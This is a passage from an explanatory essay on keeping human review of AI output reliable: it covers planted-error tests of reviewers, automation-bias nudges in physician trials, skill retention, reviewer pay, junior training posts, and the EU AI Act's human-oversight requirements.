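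*Math after AI* (Windows on Theory, 2026) is more hopeful. It argues that mathematicians could come to value something other than proving theorems, since the work scientists valued most has changed over the centuries. Scientists have also supported themselves in many ways, from military engineering to day jobs in law, but they have always had a community of peers. These are all personal essays, and Sadhukhan admits not knowing how many young people will be put off. Enrollment figures over the next few years would be better evidence.

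### AI companies as employers of experts

AI development also creates demand for expert judgment. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write tasks and grade answers for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. That is about 17,600 hours of work a day, equivalent to roughly 2,200 full-time jobs.

This weakens the claim that nobody will pay for evaluation, but the money goes mostly to people who learned their profession elsewhere. An AI developer can hire a cardiologist for an afternoon without having contributed to their decade of training, so it has the same reason as a law firm to free-ride on training that others provide.

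### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The most direct way to find out whether reviewers are paying attention is to plant errors in the material they review. Airports already do this with software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

The results can also help estimate how many real errors get through. Suppose a law firm plants 50 errors in AI-written memos and its reviewers catch 40, or 80%. If they also find 12 real errors, there were probably about 15 in total, and the reviewers missed about three. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 67% to 89%. The estimate also assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. To test for omissions, the firm could delete the paragraph about a recent statute from a sound memo and see whether the reviewers notice. It would need to record every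 planted error and correct it before the memo reached a client.

The Pakistani trial shows that this kind of test can reveal a weakness that training had not removed. It is less certain that testing also keeps reviewers alert. In later laboratory experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets when given short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. Planted errors might help reviewers of AI output similarly, but a visual search is much simpler than reading a treatment plan.

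### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers could also record their own verdict before they see the AI's. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues did this, but still gave up their right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the assistant was wrong. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2026 randomized trial in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. So there is little evidence yet that the order greatly affects the final decision.

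Recording a verdict first also lets the organization keep an independent judgment even if the reviewer later changes their mind. The methods for correcting a model judge need such judgments. But reviewers have to do the whole task themselves, which uses up most of the time that AI would have saved, so recording verdicts first may be practical only for a random sample.

An easier option is to warn reviewers when an answer looks doubtful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three models of different families. Qazi and colleagues report that this group scored 7.6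 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signal would probably work less well on the model's own errors, because the three models may share the misconception that produced them. Explanations are not a reliable substitute for warnings. Bokov and colleagues cite another experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with a visual explanation.

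### Practice, pay and training posts

The evidence from colonoscopy studies is mixed on whether regular work without AI is enough to preserve a skill. Doctors in both Poland and Japan kept doing some examinations without AI, but detection fell only in Poland.

Aviation has more experience with this problem. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft mostly well, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. If the same is true of other professions, practice sessions should concentrate on diagnosing problems rather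 than routine execution.

First Proof gave its referees modest funding, and paying more could make more of the existing experts available. In a trial at the journal *Critical Care Medicine*, offering $250 raised the share of invited reviewers who agreed from about 48% to 53%, and the reviews were no better or worse. The effect was small, but $250 is also a small payment for a specialist's day of work.

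None of this produces new experts. For that, employers would need jobs in which juniors learn by evaluating. *The professional judgment gap* (Runyon, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Hidenori Tanaka has called on companies to redesign entry-level jobs so that juniors still develop judgment. For example, a junior lawyer might write their own analysis of a case, compare it with a model's, and defend the differences to a partner.

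There seems to be no long-term trial of such a post. The fact-checkers that Jain and colleagues studied became more accurate with practice, which suggests that people can learn to evaluate by evaluating, at least on a narrow task. The experiments on learning suggest that trainees should attempt the work themselves and use AI mainly for explanations. Someone still has to pay, and a firm that did so alone would run the same risk of losing its trainees. A professional body could spread the cost by charging every firm a levy, as some countries do for apprenticeships.

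### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret their output correctly, override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

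The high-risk category includes AI that courts use to research and interpret the law, and much AI in medical devices. It generally doesn't include a law firm's research tool, a coding assistant or a model that writes proofs.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the date the duties would start for most high-risk uses, including courts, and August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

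Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors an overseer must catch. A hospital could give its physicians a course on automation bias and the authority to overrule the AI without finding out how often they notice its mistakes. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken a similar course and were free to ignore ChatGPT, but the planted errors still lowered their scores.
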